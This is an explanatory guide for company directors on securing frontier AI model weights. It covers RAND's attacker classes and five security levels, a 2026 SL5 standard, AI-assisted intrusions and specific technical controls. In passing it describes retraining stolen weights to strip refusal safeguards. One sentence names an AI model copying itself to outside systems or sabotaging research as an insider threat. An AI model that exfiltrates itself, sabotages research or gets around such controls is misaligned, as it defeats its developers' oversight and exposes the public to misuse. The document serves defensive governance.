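# Judging the Protection of AI Model Weights: The Information Security Knowledge a Company Director Needs

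## What model weights are and what a director is asked to judge

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. They determine nearly everything the model can do, and they are stored in files that can be copied like any others. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the company that made it. Companies that build frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time, guard their weights against thieves ranging from hobbyists to foreign intelligence services. Their directors have to judge whether management guards the weights well enough. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) reports a finding that both companies lack sufficient protection against state-backed attackers.

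### How training makes the file

A modern AI model is a network of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. A weight is thus the strength of one connection between units, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*. The report is a scientific review written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies.

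Training software sets the weights automatically, starting from more or less random values. For a language model, the software feeds in a piece of text, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with what actually comes next, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this for billions or trillions of examples. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

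The next step is post-training, in which the company trains the model further on chosen examples and rewards the answers it wants, including refusals of dangerous requests. This changes the values of the weights but usually not their number. For instance, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro by post-training its earlier Kimi K3. Both models have 2.8 trillion parameters (the field's usual word for weights when counting them), but the newer one scores 3.5 points higher on *JFinBench* (2026), a test drawn from Japanese financial certification exams. Running the finished model is called inference. The weights stay fixed, and the chips use them to compute an answer to a user's question.

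The size of the file is the number of weights multiplied by the number of bits that store each one. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists a model of 27 billion parameters that takes up 51.8 gibibytes (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte) at 16 bits per weight, and 28.8 at 8 bits. Frontier models are about a hundred times larger. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Moonshot's documentation, as quoted in a user's comment on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, K3 stores its weights at 4 bits, which makes 1.4 terabytes. The programmer Willison (2026) recorded a download of 1.56 terabytes, and the difference is probably scaling factors and some parts kept at higher precision. At 16 bits the same model would fill 5.6 terabytes.

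The US research organisation RAND (2024) considers the large size of weight files an advantage for the defender, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice and stop than the transfer of a document. The advantage is real but modest. It depends on somebody measuring how much data leaves the network. A thief who can run software next to the weights may also be able to halve the size of a 16-bit file before moving it, and 1.56 terabytes fits on a portable drive.

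### Where the copies are

"The file" is a simplification, because a working company has many copies. RAND distinguishes five environments that need protection: training, research on trained models, internal use by staff, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. A training cluster holds the weights as they change and saves snapshots, so that a hardware fault does not wipe out weeks of work. Each group of chips that answers users needs the complete weights in its memory, so a popular model has many copies. Those machines must also be reachable online at all hours, so the company cannot protect the weights by locking them in a room with no network.

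Much of the hardware belongs to other companies. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, a profile written for investors, describes agreements that give Anthropic computing capacity from Amazon, from Google with Broadcom, and from SpaceX's Colossus clusters. Running a model on a partner's chips requires having its weights there, so these deals can put copies in buildings that other companies own and staff.

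Employees' own machines may also hold copies of the weights. In *Security*, a talk by the co-lead of a task force working towards the highest of RAND's levels, Thiergart (2025) said that some researchers still had weights on their laptops and that the practice would probably shrink. The remark was informal and is eighteen months old. A director can get a better answer by asking management for a list of every place that holds a complete copy. If the list takes several weeks to produce, management may not have been keeping track of the copies. RAND includes extra, less secure copies among the ways attackers get round an otherwise sound defence.

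### What a thief gains

The most obvious gain from stealing a model's weights is the money saved. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief avoids that expense, along with the data collection and research behind the model. According to RAND, the thief would then need only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it (inference). The architecture, the plan of how the model's units connect, is far smaller than the weights, and a thief might infer it from their structure. RAND estimated the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

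Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot deliberately released, suggests how low that second barrier is. By the time Willison wrote about the release, seven providers were selling access to the model through one marketplace, most of them at Moonshot's own price. A copy of the model card on Dell's portal lists one of Dell's commercially available servers as a compatible platform. Few individuals own such an expensive machine, but a well-funded criminal group could rent the capacity, and a state could easily afford it.

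Theft also lets the thief escape the model's safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that stay on the company's servers, such as filters that block dangerous questions and monitors that look for abuse. The rest are tendencies to refuse requests, which post-training has built into the weights, and anyone who holds the weights can train them out. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a known weakness of open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights. Developers are working on models that resist such retraining, and OpenAI reported that deliberately retrained versions of its open models did not reach its threshold for high capability. Other researchers have still disabled safeguards by retraining models on harmful examples, so a board should not count on a model's built-in safeguards to keep working after a theft.

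The company also cannot undo a theft. It can cancel a leaked password, but it has no way to disable stolen weights. Even if it trains a better model, the stolen one will keep working, and the company cannot correct that copy or see what people ask it. Hosting sites can remove public copies, which Bengio and colleagues think deters casual users, but anyone who has saved the file privately still has it. Because the company still has its original, it may not know that a theft happened.

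How long stolen weights stay valuable is debatable. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, which suggests that a thief gains some months. Those months may matter a great deal if the stolen model can help with a weapon or a cyberattack and no downloadable model can. In response to the objection that a short lead makes theft less serious, Thiergart argues that rivals have more reason to sabotage each other's models when they draw level. If so, a board that worries less about theft for this reason should worry more about tampering.

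That makes it important to keep four harms apart:

- **Theft of weights:** someone copies the learned numbers out of the company's systems without permission, which security staff call exfiltration.
- **Tampering with training systems:** someone alters the data, the code or the model, and the company goes on using a model that is weaker than it believes or that has a hidden flaw.
- **Theft of research ideas:** someone takes the methods behind the model, which can amount to a couple of lines of code and so, as Thiergart points out, are much harder to secure.
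- **Distillation:** someone trains another model on the outputs of the company's model, which copies some of its abilities without touching the weights.

A limit on outgoing traffic may stop someone from removing terabytes of data but not a few lines of code. RAND's study covered only the weights, not the secrecy of source code and training data or the integrity of the model. When management reports progress in RAND's terms, directors learn something about weight theft and should ask about the rest separately.

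### What the board does and what management does

The chief information security officer (CISO) and the security staff choose the security controls, decide who gets access, watch for intruders and respond when they find one. Directors meet only a few times a year, too seldom to do this work well. Their job is to decide how much risk of theft the company may accept, make sure management has the money and authority to stay within that limit, and check what management tells them. In many companies, they can check it against a written commitment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve developers with published policies on severe risks, which cover information security and accountability, among other things.

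A director can test management's account without suspecting the CISO of dishonesty, because an honest CISO can still be wrong. RAND interviewed 32 experts and found that they largely agreed about what weaker attackers can do but disagreed much more about the strongest ones. Bengio and colleagues note that companies also lack the classified intelligence that governments hold about those attackers. RAND argues for a shared vocabulary because one security team's idiosyncratic view can affect people outside the company who had no say in it.

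Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

So the board has to work with claims, and the form of the claim decides whether it can. "Our weights are secure" is useless to a director. Short of the weights turning up on the internet, no finding would show it to be false. Compare an invented statement from the management of an imaginary company:

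> On 30 November 2026, a criminal hacking group or a dishonest employee would probably have failed to copy the weights of our two most capable models from any of the nine places that hold a complete copy, including both cloud partners' sites. An outside red team tried for ten weeks and stopped on 14 November without obtaining a complete copy. We attach its report, which lists three weaknesses we have not yet fixed.

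(A red team is a group hired to attack a system as a real adversary would.) A director can check five parts of this statement: the asset, the attacker, the promised result, the date and the evidence.

Management's claim covers two models stored in nine places. A director can ask how management arrived at nine, whether snapshots from training count, and whether the red team tested the partners' sites or only the company's own. The claim names the attacker as a criminal group or a dishonest employee, so management has not promised protection against a foreign intelligence service. RAND's five security levels are each tied to a class of attacker so that this part of a claim can be compared between companies.

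A director told that the defence would "probably" hold should ask over how many attempts. RAND cautions that its own estimates of what attackers can do refer to a single operation. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A defence that will probably stop any given attack may therefore well fail within a few years against an opponent who keeps trying.

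The date of an assurance matters because both the company and its attackers may have changed since. If the company signs a contract for a new data centre, the nine places become ten. Attackers also get better tools. In May 2025, Thiergart cited someone who had used an OpenAI model to find a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the defenders, in the core of the Linux operating system.

The example gives the results of a test by outsiders, including the failures. These results are stronger evidence than a list of installed controls, because an installed control may not work. Disclosing the three open weaknesses makes the statement more credible and gives the board something to follow up at its next meeting.

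Published claims about security tend to include only some of the details a director needs. ailabwatch, a newsletter critical of the AI companies, quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, under which its ASL-3 standard should make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic says it has put the standard in place. The claim specifies an asset and a result, but not which attackers fall outside "most", which is what a director most needs to know. Google DeepMind's framework, in the version the newsletter describes, recommended controls "generally aligned" with particular RAND levels as models became more capable. The reference to RAND identifies an attacker, but a recommendation about controls is not a promise that they will stop anyone, and ailabwatch found no mechanism by which outsiders could hold the company to it. A director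 of either company can ask management for the missing details.

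## Attacker classes and the five RAND security levels

The levels that Google DeepMind's framework refers to come from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, then worked out what a company would need to stop each class. A director who remembers the five classes can work out most of the protection a level should provide.

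### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes operational capacities and numbers them OC1 to OC5. They describe operations, so one attacker can appear in more than one class. A skilled criminal group that tries the same trick on thousands of companies is running an OC2 operation. If the same group spends months and a lot of money on one target, that operation is OC3.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Typical attackers |
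|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Their own hacking tools | Lone professional hackers; strong groups on a low-priority job |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; the insider has legitimate access instead | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled staff |
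| OC4 | 100 people, including specialists in recruiting agents and in physical operations | A year | $10 million | A state's powers, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | $1 billion | The same powers, plus access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

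Each class can do everything that the classes below it can. The budget grows tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. The step from OC3 to OC4 is larger than the extra money alone would make it, because an OC4 attacker also has the powers of a state.

OC4 deserves more of a board's attention than its rank suggests. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. These are routine work for an intelligence service, while OC5 covers only a handful of operations worldwide. If management tells the board that nobody can stop a determined foreign state, a director can ask whether that means OC4 or OC5.

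OC3 includes both criminal syndicates and unhappy researchers, who have little in common. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, but it admits that the defences only partly overlap. A company can therefore be strong against one and weak against the other. Companies that have spent years fending off outside hackers are likely to be weaker against their own staff.

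### How RAND judged what each class can do

Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed, six were government national security staff, six were prominent figures in the security industry, fourteen worked at frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), four were independent AI experts who had once worked at such companies, and two specialised in insider threats. With their help and a review of the literature, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights or get closer to them, which it calls attack vectors. They fall into nine categories:

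- running unauthorised code on the company's machines
- stealing or guessing passwords and other credentials
- breaking the system that controls access
- going round that system, for example through a forgotten copy
- attacks that only work on AI systems
- reaching isolated networks, or picking up signals that equipment leaks
- entering buildings or handling devices
- compromising suppliers
- bribing, blackmailing or planting people

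An attack made the list if RAND found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that had never become public. The experts then estimated how likely a single operation of each class would be to carry out each attack successfully. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. Two rows of the resulting table show how differently attacks spread across the classes:

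| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired by the company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

An amateur has at most one chance in five of finding a zero-day that helps. A lone professional has a slightly better chance, a criminal syndicate will probably find one, and a state almost certainly will. No attacker less capable than a state has more than one chance in five of planting an employee. An ordinary state operation has roughly an even chance, and a top-priority one will usually succeed.

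RAND used these scores to decide which defences belong at which security level. A defence enters at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 for the attack it counters. By this rule, protection against zero-days starts at SL2 and protection against planted employees at SL4. An attack with a 15% chance of working scores 1, so it counts as infeasible, and the matching level need not include a defence against it. After applying the rule, RAND adjusted the lists in several rounds with the experts.

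The scores also apply only to an average technology company with basic defences, so a 5 under OC5 does not predict how a well-defended company would fare. An attack counts as a success if it gets the attacker usefully closer to the weights, even if the attacker does not obtain them. The scores are not true averages. Most experts commented on a minority of the attacks, and RAND describes the scores as a "center of mass" of their opinions.

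The numbers are also least reliable where a board most needs them, at the line between SL3 and SL4. Opinions varied little about ordinary hacking but a great deal about physical entry, suppliers, leaked signals and human agents, which are the areas where a state differs most from a criminal gang. By the table's scores, nine attacks are infeasible for everyone up to OC3 but feasible for some state operation (RAND's text counts eight), and seven of the nine come from those disputed areas.

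RAND thinks that where its estimates are wrong, they probably underestimate attackers. Capable states will have methods that the experts have never heard of. These states also reuse what they build, so a flaw that would cost $500,000 to buy or develop costs almost nothing to use again if a state already has it from an earlier operation. A CISO might overlook this when arguing that the price of a flaw makes an attack unlikely.

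### What each level promises and requires

Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, corresponds to one attacker class. RAND says a system "can likely thwart" the corresponding attackers at SL1 and SL3, and most of them at SL2 and SL4. It is more cautious about SL5, where a company "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority state operations. For each level, RAND also describes a benchmark, which lists the measures it estimates to be the minimum. Each benchmark includes the measures from the levels below it.

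A company meets most of the requirements of **SL1** by buying standard products. It keeps its data with a reputable cloud provider, requires a second proof of identity at login, logs who opens sensitive files and gives new employees basic training. RAND advises companies at this stage against inventing their own security tools, because these tend to create more flaws than they fix.

**SL2** is good industry practice with no gaps. The weights stay on servers, never on local devices, so the researchers' laptops that Thiergart described in 2025 would have failed this level. The company keeps its encryption keys in a dedicated system, guards its data centres, tracks every copy of the weights and has outsiders review its security. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks left at this level.

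At **SL3** the company has to assume that the attacker already works there, has a zero-day, or knows the system better than the people who built it. It therefore reduces the number of people and programs that can access the weights. People who still need to work with them use software that makes copying difficult, and a second person must approve sensitive actions (multi-party authorisation). The company also sets decoys for intruders, runs an insider threat programme, and hires an elite red team that sees the designs and code and acts as a dishonest employee would.

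At **SL4** the company stops relying on software for its most important protections. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight storage. Confidential computing, a feature of some chips, shields the weights from the rest of the machine while the chip is using them. The company also vets its investors, occasionally tests its employees' integrity, searches for zero-days in its own systems, and continually tests its defenses by trying to steal its own weights. RAND expects SL4 to hurt convenience and productivity considerably more than SL3.

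**SL5** requires all weights not serving customers to be kept on a network with no connection to the outside world, with rules that prevent even authorised staff from carrying much data out of the room. Hardware and software must come from the company itself or from extremely reliable suppliers, executives must have personal protection, and overall security must match what the US government requires for its most sensitive secrets. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was impossible to achieve at the time and would probably require help from national security agencies.

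RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. An attacker with a zero-day may get through one layer, so the others have to stop the theft. Directors can ask how many layers stand between an intruder and the weights, and whether a single stolen administrator's account would let an intruder through more than one of them.

The experts largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2, and some would have made SL3 slightly stricter or looser. They disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 list would hold off every attacker, while others thought no list would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's benchmarks for SL4 and SL5 are a compromise between those positions.

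### Two meanings of "being at SL3"

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, describes the security of frontier AI companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) places the two companies at or just below level three of a five-level scale. Such descriptions can mean that a company has put RAND's listed SL3 measures in place, or that a criminal syndicate or a dishonest employee would probably fail to steal the weights. RAND defines the level by whether such attackers would probably fail, and says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

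A company can have every measure listed for a security level and still be unable to stop the attackers that level is meant to stop. Some measures may not work in practice. For example, a rule that a second person must approve each access to the weights gives no protection if colleagues approve one another's requests without reading them. The lists are also 2024 estimates of the minimum a company needs, and the people who drew them up disagreed about some of the items.

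A more basic problem is that the 38 attacks are largely separate ways to reach the same file. RAND warns that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for a weakness in another. For example, a company might put every SL3 measure in place around its official copies, while a research team moves a model to an old test cluster to track down a bug. An auditor who checked the official copies against the list would find nothing missing, but a thief could still steal the model from the test cluster.

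Alongside the SL3 label, *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which access given to an outside contractor let an unauthorised group reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. The incident does not refute the label, because reaching a model is much less than copying its weights. But it does show that attackers can get in through a supplier, and suppliers are on the SL3 list.

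The list is more useful for finding weak security than for confirming that security is strong. A company may lack one item because it reaches the same goal another way, but RAND says a company can use the list as a benchmark to see whether it consistently falls short of what experts expect. A director should therefore take it seriously if many measures are missing, and should still check the test results if none are.

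One complaint about numbered levels in general is that they measure how well a company enforces its policy, even though perfect enforcement can't make up for a gap in the policy. RAND accepts part of this complaint and warns that an overly prescriptive framework can distract a company from its particular needs. But RAND's lists also include attempts to break in, which grow more demanding from SL2 upwards, and a good red team can show that a policy doesn't work even when everyone obeys it. The complaint is fair when a company ticks off the controls and skimps on the testing. If management uses the label, a director can ask them to make the same claim without it by saying who would probably fail to steal the weights and who has tried.

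### The 2026 standard for SL5

RAND defined SL5 as a list of goals, some of which nobody yet knew how to meet with products on the market. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) began turning those goals into requirements that engineers can build to. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. They thank OpenAI's CISO and Anthropic's deputy CISO, among others, but note that this does not imply endorsement. By 2028 or 2029, the task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

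Version 0.1, dated March 2026, covers only what a company has to start years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It adds SL5 requirements to ten groups of controls in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. Thiergart and colleagues left most ordinary high-security controls for later versions, so a company that met every requirement in version 0.1 would still not be at SL5.

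The design starts with an air-gapped network, meaning one with no connection to any other. The machines that handle the weights directly sit inside it, in still more isolated areas called weight enclaves. Only tested and cryptographically signed code runs there, and researchers cannot type in new code as they go. A physical limit on bandwidth keeps the weights from leaving an enclave even if the other defences fail. Anything too large for that limit has to be carried by hand on encrypted storage devices.

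Each enclave has to fit in one building, which Thiergart and colleagues say may make it infeasible to train a model across several distant sites. The buildings follow US rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, with shielding to keep radio signals from leaking out, no wireless devices and, wherever safety codes allow, no windows. Staff fall into five tiers of vetting. Only those in the top tier may enter unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times.

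The standard also has a wider scope than RAND's 2024 study. It covers tampering and disruption as well as theft, and it protects research, software and the data that goes into and comes out of the models. Thiergart and colleagues class an AI model that tries to copy itself to outside systems or sabotage research as a kind of insider, but version 0.1 of the standard has no measures specific to that threat.

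They mainly have in mind a company close to automating its own AI research. They expect such a company to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it would give up less by isolating its network. The network they describe is for developing, training and using models inside the company. If the company also serves the same model to customers online, those copies need their own protection, and a director who hears "our research network is on course for SL5" should ask about them.

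Some experts doubt that any of these protections can work against a state, and RAND's study offers some support for that view. It lists US intelligence agencies and the Iranian nuclear programme among the well-defended organisations that have suffered severe breaches. Its experts also gave an OC5 operation a 60–80% chance of gaining digital access to an air-gapped network. The scores for this kind of attack assume that the air gap is in place.

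The same row of the table gives an OC4 operation only a 20–40% chance of getting into an air-gapped network, so isolation should stop many of the common state operations. Getting terabytes out is harder than getting in, which is why the standard adds the physical limit on bandwidth. SL5 requires only a plausible claim to stop most top-priority operations. The doubters are right that a board should not believe a promise of safety from every state, but the board should still protect the weights from operations that better security would defeat.

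A more practical objection, and a harder one to answer, is that companies may find the isolation and supplier restrictions unbearable, adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. Version 0.1 already replaces some government requirements. A company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the secure rooms, and the company's own vetting replaces government clearance. Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting tiers the strongest approximation of government clearance that a private company can manage, but they list whether private vetting is good enough as an open question. Directors can ask which government requirements the company has replaced, with what, and whether anyone outside the company has inspected the result.

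### Separate levels for research ideas

A company could keep every copy of its weights safe and still lose the method for training its next model. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scale to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. These are valuable partly because they save computing power. Better methods halved the amount language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

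Algorithmic insights are hard to contain because they are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Participants in the study pointed out that even the attention mechanism, a central idea in modern language models, could have leaked through a casual conversation at a party.

The method was similar to the 2024 study's, but on a smaller scale. At a workshop in May 2025, twenty experts, half of them attending in person, judged whether each class of attacker could carry out each attack. The list grew to 44 attacks in the same nine categories. Most carry over from the list for weight theft, but six are new, including attacks involving former employees, drawing secrets out of people in conversation, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts rated several attacks feasible even for amateurs, because these attacks exploit the company's lapses, such as exposed passwords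 and badly configured systems.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker, and rename the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, with W for weights. The main tool is compartmentalisation, or dividing the research so that few people know all of it. At ISL2, teams informally limit sensitive work to those who need it. At ISL3, the company sets up formal compartments with lists of authorised people, bans personal devices, and uses software to look for unusual behaviour by staff. At ISL4, it separates the compartments with encryption, restricts foreign travel, and reviews what employees publish. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most secret compartments or work remotely on protected ideas, and some staff may have to live on site.

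AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, which strict compartments prevent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect the conflict between security and productivity to be sharper for ideas than for weights. Some of their experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the costly physical measures were worthwhile, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought them essential against a state. Because opinion differs by background, a board would benefit from hearing from both groups.

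With two scales, a company can be at a different level on each. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas, which may be reasonable if it thinks the weights are the more likely target. Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips and engineers to use it, as a large state would. When management reports a single level, a director should find out which scale it refers to.

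### What AI does to the attacker classes

RAND's experts scored the attackers before AI systems could do much of the hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, challenges the idea that attackers fall into distinct classes of capability. Anthropic concludes that AI has removed most of the advantage in labour and tools that state-backed teams had over individuals, and that investigators can no longer tell from an attack's sophistication who is behind it.

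Several of the cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid. One operator used ten rented machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys left in the code. Another affiliate broke into a software supplier and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, the attackers used one stolen developer token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

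State hackers also benefit from AI. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware, and rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it. None of these hackers used Anthropic's strongest models. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* notes that one of these models, Mythos, was the first to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of hacking skill. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, also expects AI to strengthen attackers with few resources.

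The scale can account for part of this because RAND defines each class by comparison. An OC3 operation, for example, is roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals working for months. If one criminal's AI agents can do that work, the criminal is running an OC3 operation, whatever the budget. The definitions stay the same, but more people qualify for the higher classes. A company at SL2 is then protected against fewer of the world's lone hackers than in 2024, even if its defences have not changed.

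AI has narrowed the gap most between OC1 and OC3, and in the purely digital part of what states do. The physical and human parts have changed less, because a criminal with a very good model still has no legal cover, no way to order a telephone company to intercept calls, and no agents who have spent years getting themselves hired. These abilities distinguish OC4 and OC5 from the lower classes.

The cases are weaker evidence about well-defended companies. Many of the attackers looked for exposed passwords and unpatched systems, which even the measures listed for SL1 and SL2 address. Anthropic also chose the most notable cases it found, and could see only what people did with its own models. But the speed of the attacks is a problem at any level. SL3 relies partly on people watching for suspicious activity, and an intruder who needs three hours could finish before anyone reads the alert.

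RAND's feasibility scores are more out of date than its definitions. In 2024 it marked seven of the 38 attacks as likely to change very rapidly, including social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and the attacks specific to AI. Finding zero-days was not one of the seven, but AI had helped with that too by the time of Thiergart's talk. Management should be able to tell the board when it last reassessed what each class of attacker can do. If management still relies on the 2024 scores, its claim to be at SL3 covers only what criminals could do in 2024.

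## How weights and training systems are protected technically

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten controls that protect the weights of the company's stronger models, mainly against criminals, activists and industrial spies. Most of these controls are standard practice in security-conscious companies, so a director of any AI company can use the list to ask management what it has in place.

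| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Egress limits | Cap how fast data can leave sensitive environments |
| Multi-party authorisation | Requires a second employee to approve access to weights |
| Software allowlisting | Lets only pre-approved programs run on employees' devices |
| Hardware security keys | Prove identity with a physical key that works only on the genuine site |
| Device authorisation | Lets only approved company machines log in to systems that hold weights |
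| Cloud storage restrictions | Block anyone from saving weights outside the company's own storage |
| Short privileged sessions | Make users of powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour |
| Network segmentation | Separates systems of different sensitivity, so that a break-in spreads less easily |
| Central monitoring | Collects logs in one place and flags unusual patterns |
| Network source rules | Refuse sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even with valid credentials |

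According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the next edition, Anthropic listed the same ten controls and redacted caveats on six without saying which six. Outsiders therefore can't tell which controls have known gaps, but a director of the company can ask to read the caveats.

### Fewer copies and narrower access

Deleting a copy of the weights prevents any further attack on that copy. Cloud storage restrictions help limit the number of copies by stopping careless or malicious staff from saving the weights to unapproved locations. They work only on storage that the cloud provider's rules cover, so they would not stop someone from copying the file to a portable drive. They also don't reduce the number of approved copies, which depends on the business. In February, for example, Anthropic was offering its Opus 4.6 model through its own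 service and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that the copies of a model's weights that serve customers are more exposed than those in training. During training, the weights keep changing and stay in a few closely managed clusters. A finished model sits unchanged for long periods on rented machines in many places, where the AI company controls the software but someone else owns the hardware. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic expects this exposure to grow as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies in quality.

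Keeping fewer copies has drawbacks. Researchers like to keep old snapshots so they can rerun an experiment or find out when a fault first appeared, and a company gives up revenue or capacity with each cloud it leaves.

A company can also let people use a model without letting them read the weights. Most staff who work with a model need only its answers or some measurements, so the company can put the weights behind a service that accepts a short list of requests, such as running a prompt or a standard test, and returns only the result. Someone who steals a researcher's account can then misuse the model but cannot download the weights through the service.

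Under this arrangement, the service's administrators may still be able to reach the file, and a bug could let the service do more than its designers intended. A smaller service has fewer places for such bugs, which is one reason Thiergart wants companies to simplify their systems radically. The arrangement is inconvenient mainly for people who study a model's inner workings, because they want to read and change individual weights, and each new kind of experiment may need a new approved request.

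### Logins, devices and network boundaries

Four of the ten controls deal with stolen credentials. A hardware security key defeats the common trick of luring an employee to a fake login page, because the key responds only to the genuine one. But after login, the employee's computer holds a login token, a small piece of data that saves the user from having to prove their identity again at every click. The ShinyHunters affiliate described earlier collected thousands of these tokens. Device authorisation and network source rules are meant to make a stolen token useless on the thief's own machine, and hourly logins limit how long it works.

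The remaining danger is an intruder who works through the employee's own computer, which is an approved device on an approved network with a valid session. In an hour, an intruder could also get a good part of the way through a cloud takeover like the three-hour one described earlier. These four controls cause researchers little inconvenience beyond frequent logins and the loss of their personal machines for sensitive work.

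Software allowlisting helps defend against hijacked computers by blocking programs that nobody has approved, including malware. It can't stop an attacker from exploiting a flaw in an approved program or misusing an approved tool. Anthropic says it applies this control to employees' devices, so a director can ask whether an equally strict rule applies to the servers that hold the weights. Allowlisting probably annoys researchers more than any other control on the list, because they constantly write and install new software and have to wait for approvals.

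With network segmentation, an intruder who gets into the office email system still has to cross another boundary to reach the weights. The boundaries need openings, though, because training jobs read data, staff log in and monitoring software collects logs. Teams also ask for extra exceptions to finish a project and may forget to close them. Management should be able to tell the board how many exceptions exist and when someone last reviewed them.

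An air gap is the most extreme form of segmentation. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes prototypes of the company's main workflows under extreme security, built mostly to measure the loss of productivity. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run some inference systems in isolated environments soon. The prototypes did not include matching physical security, and Anthropic has not published the productivity loss it measured. That figure would help any board deciding whether to aim for SL5, and Anthropic's own directors can ask for it.

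### Egress limits and the size of the file

If an intruder gets past all of this and reaches the weights, an egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave the network, gives the security team time to notice. The transfer time is the file's size in bits divided by the connection speed. For example, a 2-terabyte file is 16 trillion bits. Transferring it takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, and 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second, a hundredth of that speed.

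| Size of the copy | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 megabits per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 1.9 days | 18.5 days |
| 500 gigabytes (compressed 4-fold) | 1.1 hours | 11 hours | 4.6 days |
| 125 gigabytes (compressed 16-fold) | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |

A limit that lets the file out in 18.5 days is useful if the security team usually finds intruders within a week, but nearly worthless if finding them takes two months. A director should also ask how long detection took in the last few tests.

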